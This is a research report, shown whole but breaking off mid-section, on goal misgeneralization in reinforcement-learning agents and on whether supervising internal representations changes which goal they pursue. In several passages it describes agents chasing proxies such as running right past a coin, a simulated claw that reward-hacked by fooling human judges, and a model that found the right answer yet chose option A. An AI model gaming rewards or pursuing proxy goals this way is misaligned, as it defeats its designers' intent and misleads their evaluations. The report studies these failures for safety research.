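# Does supervising an agent's internal representations change which goals it generalizes?

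## The question and the terms it needs

CoinRun is a simple video game that researchers use to study reinforcement learning, the training of an agent by trial, error and reward. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

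The reward was correct, but going right and getting the coin coincided throughout training, and the agent learned to go right, which its designers did not care about. More varied levels help, where designers can supply them. Another remedy is to supervise the agent's internal representations. The coin's position is available from the game engine, so designers can train the agent's network to track the coin as well as to earn reward. The hope is that an agent that tracks the coin will also pursue it. Whether it will depends on several steps that are easy to confuse with one another.

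### Policy, reward and representation

A policy is an agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less.

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) divides that network into two parts. An encoder turns the observation (in CoinRun, the image on the screen) into a list of numbers, called the representation, and a second network turns the representation into an action. More loosely, "representation" means the activations at any layer that the network then uses to compute its action.

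To find out what a representation contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the situation from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a linear probe, which multiplies the activations by a learned matrix, adds a learned constant and turns the result into a prediction. If a probe can predict the coin's position on levels it was not trained on, the activations contain that position in an easily readable form.

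A probe leaves the agent as it was. An auxiliary loss changes it, by adding a second training objective that the same representation must serve:

total loss = main loss + λ × auxiliary loss

The main loss comes from the reward. For the auxiliary loss, the designer might attach a small output layer that predicts the coin's coordinates from the representation, and measure its errors. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce both losses, and the weight λ sets how much the auxiliary loss matters. The coordinates are privileged information, which means the simulator supplies them to the agent only during training. Auxiliary losses are the most common way to supervise a representation. A stricter way is to use a concept bottleneck, which is a layer of named, supervised concepts that every decision must pass through.

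The extra output layer takes no part in choosing actions. *Work in Progress* (2020) defines auxiliary tasks as those whose sole purpose is to supply additional gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the network. The method began as a way to get faster training, more robust learning and higher performance (*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, 2016), not as a way to choose goals. Echchahed and Castro point out that even for those purposes, no theory guarantees that an auxiliary task helps the main objective.

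### What "goal" means here

In this report, an agent's goal is the objective that best describes its behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in the same way. It treats behaviour as consistent with a goal if the behaviour can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the system has an internal representation of the goal or a "desire" to pursue it.

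*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a more demanding notion, the internally represented goal. A policy has such a goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain favoured outcomes. This notion may well be more interesting for advanced systems, but it would be a bad choice for the present question, because supervising the representation could then change the goal almost by definition, whatever the agent went on to do.

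A weakness of the behavioural definition is that the same behaviour usually fits several goals. "Go right" and "go to the end wall" both describe the CoinRun agent as long as the wall stops it. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the wall, it kept going. Yet the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to the spot just before the wall. Two parts of one agent had learned different substitutes for the coin, so reading the goal off any single internal quantity can mislead.

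Goals can also come in degrees. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. Their language-model agent always fetched a key when a locked door blocked its path. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. The behaviour alone does not show whether this was a weak goal of collecting keys or a habit.

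The intended goal is what the designer wants the agent to pursue, such as reaching the coin. A proxy is something else that earns the same or nearly the same reward in training, such as moving right. In goal misgeneralization, an agent trained with a correct reward stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy there. A similar problem in image recognition is the shortcut, an easy feature that predicts the right answer in training but fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of networks that recognise cows well on grass but fail when the cows are in other places.

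### Two failures that look similar

An agent can fail in a new situation because it has lost its competence or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. Only the second kind of failure is goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues show the difference with an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated as well as before but followed the partner, and incurred so many penalties that it scored worse than if it had stood still.

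Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned model of reward. If the reward model is biased, a better world model can make the agent's behavior worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. An auxiliary loss meant to correct an agent's goals could have the same effect if it only improves the agent's model of its surroundings.

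Reward hacking is different again. There the reward has a flaw, and the agent collects reward through it. Ngo and colleagues recount the case of a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that human judges thought it had succeeded. Langosco and colleagues offer a simple way to tell the two apart: a reward hacker scores well on the reward function, while a misgeneralizing agent scores badly on it once conditions change. (Usage varies. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, put "reward hacking" in their title, although their reward is correct on every training example.)

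The difference affects how much we can expect supervision to do. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that when exploiting a flaw in the reward earns more than behaving as intended, training selects against the motivation the developer wanted. An auxiliary loss then has to work against the main one. When the intended goal and the proxy earn the same reward, the main loss favors neither, and a weak auxiliary loss might be enough.

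### Why the reward leaves the goal open

We call training confounded if the intended goal and the proxy always or almost always coincide in it. For example, an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants the right-hand end (in the behavioural sense of "wants") can take the same actions on levels where the coin is at the right-hand end. If they do, they earn the same return on every level, and neither more levels of the same kind nor a more careful measurement of the reward will distinguish them.

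*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by treating the intended goal and the proxy as reward functions. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. Such levels "never offer a training signal" against pursuing the proxy optimally. Adding a few distinguishing levels may not help. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels distinguish the goals. A policy that pursues the proxy optimally everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Training never finds the exact optimum. If it accepts any policy within a margin ε of the best possible return, it can settle on the proxy policy whenever α is no larger than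 ε. With one distinguishing level in a thousand, that policy loses at most 0.001 of average return in training. It can do very badly after deployment, where distinguishing levels may be common.

The theorem proves that a misgeneralizing policy can pass training. The policy that training finds depends on the learner's inductive biases, which are the assumptions built into its architecture and training method, and partly on chance, such as the network's random starting weights. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in pictures where each shape appeared only in its own corners, and the network learned to classify the shapes by their location. A convolutional network, which processes every part of the image in the same way, could not have used that shortcut.

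In a recent case with language models, Mishra and colleagues used reinforcement learning on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the right answer was always option A, so solving the problem and picking A earned the same reward. On test questions with shuffled answers, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A about 99% of the time and got roughly 26% right, against 67% for a copy trained on shuffled answers. Larger models from the same family mostly kept solving the problems. They were trained on the same questions with the same reward, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

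Predicting the direction of a bias is harder than showing that one exists. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over a hundred maze agents to reach coloured shapes and found that they mostly favoured shape over colour. These agents' choices were also coherent, in that a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of unseen pairings, although training had not rewarded any such ranking. When an agent had learned two goals that shared a feature, reversing their order could change its preferences significantly.

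### From representation to behaviour

If the learner's biases decide, then changing what the learner represents might change the decision. For that to work, three links have to hold:

1. The representation carries the intended feature, here the position of the coin.
2. The agent's decision uses that feature.
3. Behaviour follows the feature when the proxy points elsewhere.

A toy agent with two features shows both why supervising representations could work and how it can fail. One feature gives the direction of the coin, the other the direction of the level's end. The agent multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results, and runs right if the total is positive. Suppose the representation expresses the coin with strength 1 and the end with strength 2. In training both point right, and reward pushes the total up. Gradient training raises each weight in proportion to its feature's strength,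 so if the weights start at zero, each feature's contribution to the total (weight times strength) grows in proportion to the square of its strength. Suppose the contributions reach 1 for the coin and 4 for the end. If the coin is then placed on the left, the total is 4 − 1 = 3, and the agent runs right, away from the coin. If supervision had raised the coin's strength to 3, with the same reward, the contributions would have been 9 and 4, the total would have been 4 − 9 = −5, and the agent would have run left, toward the coin. Real networks learn their features and weights together, so the toy shows only a possible mechanism.

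Each step in the toy example can fail. Confounded training data also confounds the labels. If the coin is always by the end wall, a network can predict the coin's coordinates by finding the wall. The auxiliary loss then falls even though the representation contains nothing specific to coins.

Suppose the representation carries the coin only faintly, with strength 0.1. The auxiliary output layer and a probe each have their own weights, so either can amplify the signal. But the coin barely affects the decision, since its contribution is now 0.01 against 4. Actual networks also have this gap between what can be decoded and what affects the decision. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that a trained model encoded even a property that was random noise with respect to its task. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found language-model agents whose activations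 ranked the better action first while the agents took a worse one.

Something similar appears in the written reasoning of the models that Mishra and colleagues trained on option A. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, often reached the right number and then chose A anyway. The exact rate is uncertain, since a language-model judge found this in 66% of test items and a mechanical check of the final number found it in 19%. Here too the correct answer was available and the choice did not depend on it, although this evidence comes from written reasoning rather than activations.

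Testing whether a decision uses a feature requires a causal intervention, which means changing the feature and checking whether the decision changes. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) separates this from probing. A probe first finds the direction in activation space that encodes a state. A separate test then edits the activations along that direction and checks whether the action changes as it should, with a random edit of equal size for comparison.

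Passing that test does not show which goal the agent pursues. In the original toy agent, with strengths 1 and 2, moving the coin from right to left lowers the total from 5 to 3, so the decision uses the coin, but the agent still runs right. Confounded training fixes only the sum of the two contributions, while the agent's behaviour when they conflict depends on their difference. Only a separating test, an evaluation in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour, can reveal that difference.

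### What would count as an answer

A fair trial compares agents that have the same architecture, reward and confounded training levels, and differ only in the supervision. The answer is yes if the supervised agents go for the coin clearly more often than the others in a separating test and handle enemies and obstacles equally well. The result must hold over enough training runs to rule out lucky initializations. The supervision must not add levels where the coin is away from the end, because those levels could explain the change. A causal intervention should also show that the supervised feature drives the agent's behavior.

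The answer is no if the coin's position becomes clearly readable from the activations but the agents still run past the coin as often as they did without supervision. If the position never becomes readable, the supervision has failed and the trial doesn't answer the question. If the agents stop reaching the end of the level only because they now die on the way, they have lost a capability but kept the wrong goal.

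## Building a test that separates the intended goal from the proxy

A test that separates the intended goal from the proxy can still mislead. An agent may reach the intended goal by accident or miss it through incompetence, and another agent trained the same way may behave differently.

### Choosing the levels

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts but the coin always in the same place. The variety matters because an agent that sees few layouts tends to memorize a sequence of moves. It would then fail new levels through incompetence, and researchers couldn't tell from the test what goal it had learned.

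In the test levels, an agent that pursues the proxy should do badly on the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a lemma about two goals that have exactly the same optimal policies throughout training. If a training method guarantees only a capable agent that behaves optimally in training, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal. The lemma also assumes that in some new situation *every* policy that is optimal for the proxy does very badly on the intended goal.

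Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a weaker condition, under which a level can count as distinguishing if *some* proxy-optimal policy does badly at the intended goal. In one of their mazes, the intended goal is for a mouse to fetch the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top-left corner. If walls cut off the corner, all policies are equally good at the proxy, including those that fetch the cheese. The level still counts as distinguishing, but a corner-seeking mouse might do anything there, so the stronger condition is a better guide for a test.

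### Accidents and incompetence

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed the coin less often when it was visible, even when training had always put it at the end. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten training runs, and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. The agents trained with the coin at the end earned nearly identical rewards whether the test coin was visible or invisible, so they probably collected almost all their coins by accident.

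A trial of supervision also needs this baseline for the supervised agents, because supervision might make an agent jump more or take longer routes and so hit more coins without pursuing them.

When a test offers two objects, an agent may touch the wrong one by accident, which also lowers the highest score it can be expected to reach. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, put a trained agent in a small maze with the yellow line it had learned to seek and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20% of the time. They therefore count an agent that reaches one object first in 80% of episodes as fully preferring it.

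Competence has to be measured separately from the goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek use episode length. In their maze, a trained agent takes 4 steps on average to reach an object, while an agent that moves at random takes 96. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the ordinary reward on non-distinguishing levels, to see whether the agent could still solve a maze, and scored its behaviour on distinguishing levels by the proxy, for example by whether the mouse reached the corner. The mice that did badly at reaching the cheese did well at reaching the corner, so their failure was not just poor navigation.

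### A formal definition

Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization formally, by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what happens in one episode. The behaviour might come from an "agent", which acts so as to earn some reward function R. Or it might come from a "device", a fixed rule d that turns observations into actions without aiming at anything. Since nobody knows which reward function or which rule is at work, they average over the candidates:

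p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The first line defines the agent mixture, p_agt(τ), and the second defines the device mixture, p_dev(τ), in the same way. The term p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory, and η_agt(R) is the prior, the weight R has before the behaviour is seen. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the test and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ) for the trajectories it produces there. The same quantities indicate which goal it pursues, because the probability of R given the trajectory is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

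The test of the definition used a 20 × 20 gridworld, where each candidate goal was to reach a particular square. In the table's two middle columns, lower numbers mean a better explanation.

| Behaviour | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
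| Moves at random until it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation classifies the misgeneralizing policy as goal-directed and the lost policy as not goal-directed. This was an easy case, since the researchers scripted the four behaviours rather than taking them from trained networks. They acknowledge that in large environments a useful prior over goals is hard to define and the sums quickly become intractable. For CoinRun they counted outcomes instead, and anyone who tests an auxiliary loss will probably have to do the same.

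Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting. Suppose the coin is on a platform the agent has never learned to reach, and the agent runs on to the end of the level. This meets Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the agent looks goal-directed but earns nothing. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if it can do the task well after a little more training or some other quick adjustment. An experimenter could check this by briefly training a copy of the agent on the test levels.

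### Proxies that agents have learned

In CoinRun the proxy is a direction. Langosco and colleagues built three other tests from similar games, each with a different kind of proxy. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent learned a location. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In the maze with the yellow line, the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). The reward had never favoured either colour or shape, so the choice is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

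In the third game, Keys and Chests, the proxy of collecting keys is useful for the intended goal of opening chests. The agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting whenever possible. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

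An agent's own actions can also create the situation that separates the intended goal from the proxy. Shah and colleagues built a gridworld where apples give reward, monsters take it away, and shields destroy monsters. In 25-step episodes, monsters are almost always around, so shields are valuable. When an agent trained on these episodes ran for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept favoring shields over apples. In another of their gridworlds, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left. It learned in one unending run, without a separate test. As it got better at chopping, it usually destroyed the whole forest, and it learned to chop sustainably only much later. Measuring its goal at the first peak of reward would have given a different result from measuring it at the end, so comparisons should use agents at the same stage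 of training.

The agent that followed its partner through the coloured spheres, even when the partner went the wrong way, is more relevant to supervision. It earned no reward for following, but its training included an auxiliary loss for predicting the partner's relative position, which supervised the feature that the proxy depends on. Shah and colleagues did not compare it with an agent trained without that loss, so their experiment cannot establish whether the loss encouraged the following. The result is still a warning that a prediction target chosen to speed up learning may favour a proxy.

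A test of the agent's goal should score its actions rather than its critic's estimates, because the two can follow different proxies. The CoinRun agent ran through the end wall all 114 times it reached it, even though its critic assigned a higher value to the spot in front of the wall. In a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's values. The critic and the actor, the part that chooses actions, were separate networks on top of a shared encoder, so the same representation supported two different proxies. A better encoder therefore might not correct both.

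### Why one training run is not enough

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that one of the two objects was often invisible to the agent in the test where its choice of the yellow gem had looked like a stable preference for colour. The game draws its mazes at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks them to 64 × 64 before the agent sees them. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When the agent can see only one object, going to it doesn't reveal a preference between colour and shape.

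They rebuilt the test with 5 × 5 mazes, pure colours and no dead ends. This cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes, and they trained more than 1,000 agents. In one experiment they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the particular training levels. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most of the agents strongly preferred the gem, though several competent ones had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem, so the seed alone could change whether an agent appeared to prefer colour or shape.

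Their explanation is that an agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is visible in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. If it relies on green, it will go to a green line, which looks like a preference for shape but is mostly an arbitrary choice of colour channel. The explanation is incomplete, since among agents trained on plain black backgrounds, the preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference between a yellow gem and a red line. Agents trained on a red line, which is visible in one channel only, still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

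Small comparisons can make supervision look effective when it isn't. Suppose that each training run is equally likely to produce an agent that pursues the intended goal or one that pursues the proxy, and that supervision has no effect. If a researcher trains one agent with supervision and one without, there is a 25% chance that only the supervised agent will pursue the intended goal. With three agents in each group, there is about an 11% chance that the supervised group will have at least two more agents that pursue the intended goal than the other group. With twenty in each group, the chance of a lead of five or more is still about 8%, but the chance of a lead of ten or more is only about 0.1%. Testing each agent on more levels doesn't help, because it only measures the same few agents more precisely.

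Some tests vary less between seeds. In CoinRun, agents trained from different seeds fairly consistently ran past the coin, so fewer seeds may be enough there. A sensible first step is to train several agents without supervising their representations and see how much their behavior differs.

In the largest recent study, Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents, each on a different sequence of goals, and tested each agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pairing. They also recorded how often the agent reached neither object within 200 steps, which separates indecision and incompetence from preference. Because they trained only one agent per sequence, a difference between two particular sequences could be due to the seed, but their averages over many sequences are fairly reliable. They also found that preferences learned in a first stage of training persisted after a second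 stage with a different goal. If a trial of supervision starts with previously trained agents, the supervised and unsupervised agents should therefore share the same training history.

### The bar: changing the training levels

Supervising an agent's representation should be compared with a simple alternative, adding training levels that distinguish the two goals. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents pursued the coin far more reliably. In a set of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000. Placing the coin at random in more levels helped further.

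The experiment first appeared in the blog post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021). A commenter read its chart as showing that randomly placing the coin in 2% of training levels cut goal failures to about a third. The commenter also noticed that capability failures, where the agent died or got stuck, became more frequent as randomly placed coins became more common. One guess was that the agent had learned that it must do something harder than run right, but was not yet good at it. A fair comparison with supervision should also count the increase in capability failures.

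Training levels that separate the goal from the proxy don't have to cover every case. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, and the agent generalized to coins anywhere in the level. When they lengthened the training episodes in the monster gridworld from 25 steps to 100, the agent behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200. The cheese maze needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the upper right corner and gradually widened the region. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

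The 2% figure is also not a general constant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the CoinRun experiment did not try any smaller share above zero. In their own gridworlds, they varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Ordinary training on randomly sampled levels needed about 10% in the corner maze and in a version of Keys and Chests. It needed about 1% in a third game, where the mouse should fetch the cheese and the proxy is to reach a dish that is usually in the same place.

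### Minimax regret

When distinguishing levels are rare, a training algorithm can find them and use them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. An agent that pursues the proxy loses little on average, but its regret on a distinguishing level may be close to 1. If an adversary, an algorithm that picks the training levels, selects those with the highest regret, it will keep picking distinguishing levels until the agent improves.

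The corresponding objective is minimax expected regret: choose the policy π whose regret is smallest on the worst mixture of levels Λ that the adversary can find,

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ),

where G is the expected regret. The theorem states that any policy within ε of this optimum is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever mixture of the same levels deployment brings. The proof is short. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle act optimally in each one, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of the optimum therefore has an expected regret of at most ε on every mixture, including the one in deployment.

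Ordinary training has no such guarantee, because if distinguishing levels are rare enough during training, it may accept a policy that is optimal for the proxy. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share β of deployment, and such a policy can fall short of the best return by more than C on each of them. Its average shortfall in deployment can then exceed βC. With β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, that is more than 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

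The adversary should look for high regret, not just low return. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that minimized the agent's return, in most runs about 80% of the levels it stored for the corner maze were unsolvable. No policy can earn anything on an unsolvable level, so the agent learned nothing from these levels and its regret on them was zero. A regret-seeking adversary gains nothing by choosing them.

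In practice, regret has to be estimated. The experiments used one adversary that keeps and replays the levels with the highest estimated regret, and another that also edits those levels to produce similar ones. In the corner maze, both prevented misgeneralization when 1% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, while ordinary training failed. The editing adversary did best when an exact maze solver supplied the highest possible return. It then prevented misgeneralization in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

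Without the solver, the adversary has to estimate the highest possible return from the best return seen so far. In Keys and Chests, these estimates were biased because high returns are hard to achieve by chance when chests are rare, and the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training. The regret methods also took about twice as long to train in the two cheese games. In the dish game, with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents given ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even after 1.5 billion steps, they did worse than agents trained with most of the regret methods did within 200 million. Since training time alone can change the result, supervised and unsupervised agents should get the same number of steps.

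The theorem assumes that training can reach the distinguishing levels, that the reward is correct there, and, in the basic version, that the agent can see everything relevant about the level. It does not require the designers to know the proxy in advance. When the initial training levels included no distinguishing levels and the adversary's edits could not create any, the regret methods failed too. The editing adversary succeeded from the same initial levels when its edits could move the cheese freely.

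If designers can generate levels with the coin elsewhere and reward the agent correctly on them, training on those levels is the obvious choice, and supervising representations would have to work better than that. Supervision has more to offer when such levels are unavailable, when nobody can give a reliable reward on them, or when nobody has thought of the proxy. Experiments can only imitate the last case, because anyone who builds a test that separates the goal from the proxy already knows the proxy and could train on similar levels. To imitate it, experimenters keep the test levels out of training. They should also avoid using those levels to choose settings, such as the weight λ of an auxiliary loss, because the levels would then influence the agent indirectly.

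Another experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues gives some reason to expect that supervision could work. In the dish game, the agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid marking the cheese and six identical grids marking the dish. The researchers added the extra copies to favour the proxy. When they cut the six grids to one, even ordinary training became fairly robust with few levels that distinguished the cheese from the dish. The extra copies made the agent much more likely to pursue the dish, although they added no information and the reward was the same. This resembles the toy agent, which learned to follow the stronger feature. But here the researchers changed a feature's strength in the input, whereas supervision would have to change it inside the network.

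## Finding out what the agent already represents

When an agent runs past the coin, its network may contain no information about the coin's position, or it may contain that information without using it to choose actions. An auxiliary loss that trains the network to locate the coin could help if the information is missing. If the information is already there, the loss would mostly train the network to do something it already does. An experimenter should therefore find out what the activations contain, and what the agent's decisions depend on, before choosing what to supervise.

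### Probes and their controls

An experimenter probes a CoinRun agent by freezing its network, running it on many levels, and recording one layer's activations together with the coin's position. The experimenter then trains the probe on some levels and tests it on others, with the coin in different places so that the probe can't succeed just by locating the end wall.

Even on suitable levels, a probe can be highly accurate for reasons other than what the network has learned. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) ran the usual controls on eight language models that had read technical drawings described in text. Their probe predicted how two parts of a drawing relate, for example whether two lines are parallel. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was between 0.678 and 0.720, compared with 0.125 for uniform guessing.

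The first control is Hewitt and Liang's control task, which trains the same kind of probe on shuffled labels. If that probe still scores well, it is fitting arbitrary labels, and a high score on the real labels shows little about the network. Selectivity is the score on the real labels minus the score on the shuffled ones. Here it was 0.558 to 0.597, so arbitrary fitting explained little of the result.

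Another control is to apply the probe to an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. For relations between parts, the probe scored 0.174 to 0.220 lower on untrained networks than on trained ones. A second probe predicted whether a drawing as a whole had too few, too many or just enough constraints. It scored 0.718 to 0.739 on trained networks and 0.676 to 0.690 on untrained ones, so training the network added little to its score.

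A third control is to predict the property from the raw input. A linear classifier scored only 0.372 on the relations, but a more flexible one scored about 0.70, as high as the probe. Training had therefore made information already in the input easier to read. In CoinRun, the image likewise always shows the coin, so if a probe doesn't find the coin in a layer, the earlier layers have discarded that information or left it in a form that is hard to read.

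A probe's failure to find a feature is weaker evidence than a success, because the feature may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A more flexible probe may find the feature, but it may also compute part of it itself instead of reading it from the network.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what it represents. When Liang and colleagues asked the same models to name the relations, the models scored between 0.028 and 0.344, while the probes scored 0.683 to 0.725 on the same pairs. Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 labelled pairs improved their answers substantially, which suggests that a little training can connect a model's output to information it already has.

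### Patching, ablation and steering

Patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. An experimenter might record a layer's activations with the coin on the left, insert them while the agent views the same level with the coin on the right, and check whether the agent's action changes. Ablation removes activations, usually by setting them to zero. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, such as the average difference between activations with and without a coin.

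| Method | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The feature is easy to read from this layer | Whether the decision uses it |
| Patching | The action depends on something that differs between the two runs | Whether that is the intended feature, if the runs also differ in other ways |
| Ablation | The action normally depends on these activations | Whether they carry the feature, or the network simply breaks without them |
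| Steering | A push in this direction changes the action | Whether the network relies on this direction in normal operation |

When these interventions have no effect, the feature may still matter. Other parts of the network may carry copies of it, or the experimenter may have steered in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount.

The choice of which output to measure also matters. Liang and colleagues corrupted the input and then restored the original activations at one layer, which often repaired the probe's predictions. That shows how information reaches the probe, but the model's own answer might not depend on that information. They could not reliably control the models' answers by steering them directly.

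### CoinRun: signs that the coin is missing

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) came across evidence about the coin while studying a different problem in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They wanted a CoinRun agent to ask for help in unfamiliar situations. The agent had learned to run right, and when it asked for help, an expert agent trained with the coin in random places chose its next action. They ran each experiment on 1,000 environment seeds, which are different levels, not different training runs.

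They first had the agent ask for help whenever its action probabilities showed high uncertainty. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level, and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. They then tried an anomaly detector that read the agent's penultimate layer. The detector's requests for help showed no correlation with a misplaced coin, and it did about as well as asking at random.

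To see how much better a method could do, they trained two helpers directly on the test levels. At each step, a helper chose whether the agent or the expert would act. One took the raw image as input, and the other took the agent's penultimate-layer features.

| Helper's input | Help requested, coin present | Help requested, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

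The helper given raw images consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The helper given the agent's features asked for help near ledges, where many of the coins were, whether or not a coin was present. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not capture the coin at all.

This evidence is indirect because it does not come from a probe trained to find the coin. The helpers learned whatever earned reward, and asking near ledges worked very well. Both helpers did far better than every other method, so training put little pressure on the second one to pick up a faint coin signal. The penultimate layer is also only one step from the action, and earlier layers might still represent the coin. A visible coin hardly affected Shah and colleagues' agents, but it did affect Langosco and colleagues', so some trace of it must have reached those agents'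 actions. A more direct test would train a linear probe for the coin's position at every layer, with an untrained network as a control.

Research on image recognition makes the conclusion plausible. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann and Lampinen found that when two image features predict the label equally well, networks mostly represent one of them, typically the one that was easier to decode linearly before training. Once an easy feature has reduced the training loss, learning another reduces it little further.

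### The maze agent: the cheese is present

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-maze agents, which had been trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the cheese could be elsewhere and the path forked, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner.

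The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. Three distances between the cheese, the fork and the corner were enough to predict its success with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the walking distance. That is odd for an agent that is only trying to get reward soon, because the time it takes to reach the cheese depends on the walking distance.

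An agent that often goes to the cheese must represent it somewhere. Mini and colleagues looked about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose positive values tracked the cheese's position.

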